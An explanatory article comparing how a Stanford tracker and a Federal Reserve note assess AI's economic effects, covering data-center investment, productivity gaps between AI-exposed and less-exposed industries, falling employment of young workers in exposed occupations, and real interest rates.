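METR's main measure of AI capabilities estimates how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. This task length has been doubling every several months. The measure covers technical ability on one kind of work, so it does not show whether using AI is cheaper than paying people.

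Some investment series can give early warning when they diverge. Companies build a data center before they fill it with computers, so construction tends to lead equipment spending. If capital spending kept rising while construction leveled off, supply constraints might be holding back new buildings, or companies might be shifting toward software and running costs. Capital spending by itself is a rough guide, because servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, and many companies lease data centers that do not appear in their own capital spending.

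Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with a buildout phase and not yet with widespread displacement of workers. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, similarly found small effects on jobs and productivity. They think most of the transition is probably still ahead and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI.

A buildout phase fits both views, because a new growth mode would also need data centers. The three stages describe how past technologies spread, and none of those technologies removed labor as the limit on output. If a takeoff began with automated research inside a few companies, adoption by ordinary firms might not be an early stage.

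### Comparing industries

The most useful part of the Federal Reserve note is its comparison of industries, which the Stanford tracker lacks. Soto and colleagues class information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed to AI, and utilities, construction, hospitality and transportation as the least exposed. Productivity appears to have grown faster in the exposed industries, but that was already true before generative AI, so they would look for a widening gap.

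Economists can detect an effect much sooner with a comparison like this than with national figures. Suppose highly exposed industries produce 30 percent of output and AI raises their productivity growth by three points a year. National productivity growth would rise by only 0.9 points, and it would take about ten years of data for that rise to exceed two standard errors. The gap in growth between the highly exposed industries and the rest would widen by the full three points. If that gap varied from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of four points, economists could detect the change in about two years. The comparison would also cancel out causes that affect all industries equally, such as a general recovery from a recession.

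But a widening gap would be consistent with a boom. If AI helped with some tasks while people still limited the rest, office work would grow faster and other sectors would grow slowly. In a new growth mode, machines would eventually speed up construction and transportation too, and the gap could narrow again.

Soto and colleagues would also treat a lasting change in the job market for AI-exposed workers as a sign of a broader shift. Young workers may already be experiencing such a change. The Stanford lab runs a separate dashboard based on payroll records from the firm ADP, covering 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in identified occupations in November 2022. Since then, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, it has grown 1.1 percent a year in the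 most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

Economists dispute the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the pattern remains after controlling for remote work, but it also cites a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which exposure to remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar patterns by age, but firms that encouraged AI use changed no differently from firms that did not.

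A change among young workers is also too small to affect most aggregates. A fall of 3.8 percent a year adds up to about 12 percent by April 2026. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the sample, so even if employment had fallen at that pace across all of their jobs, total employment would be only 0.9 percent lower.

Layoff figures might not show such a change at all. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers mainly through slower hiring, so job openings may be a better series to watch.

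### What would change each verdict

Neither group gives a number that would change its overall conclusion, but their methods imply how each would respond to different developments.

| Development | Stanford tracker | Federal Reserve note |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises by 1.5 points, mostly in office work | Productivity ratings usually rise to mild | A sign of broader change, as the gap between industries widens |
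| Young workers keep losing jobs in exposed occupations | No direct effect | A sign of broader change |
| Data-center investment slumps | Little effect until capital data arrive | A sign that demand has been met or that companies expect lower returns |
| Real interest rates stay near 3 percent | Rating could rise to strong | No direct effect |
| Growth accelerates in every industry | Growth ratings rise to strong | The gap between industries might not widen |

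The interest-rate case could arise soon. The ten-year real yield was 2.95 percent in early December 2026, a percentage point higher than in January, and the tracker's one-year average will not fully reflect that level until late 2027. The rating could therefore rise even if yields stay where they are, although AI probably explains only a small part of their recent increase.

A broad acceleration would be the clearest evidence of a new growth mode, and the tracker is better suited to detecting it. The industry comparison might show little difference if robots raised productivity in construction as fast as software did in finance. While AI's effects are still confined to certain industries and workers, the Federal Reserve's series are more likely to detect them.
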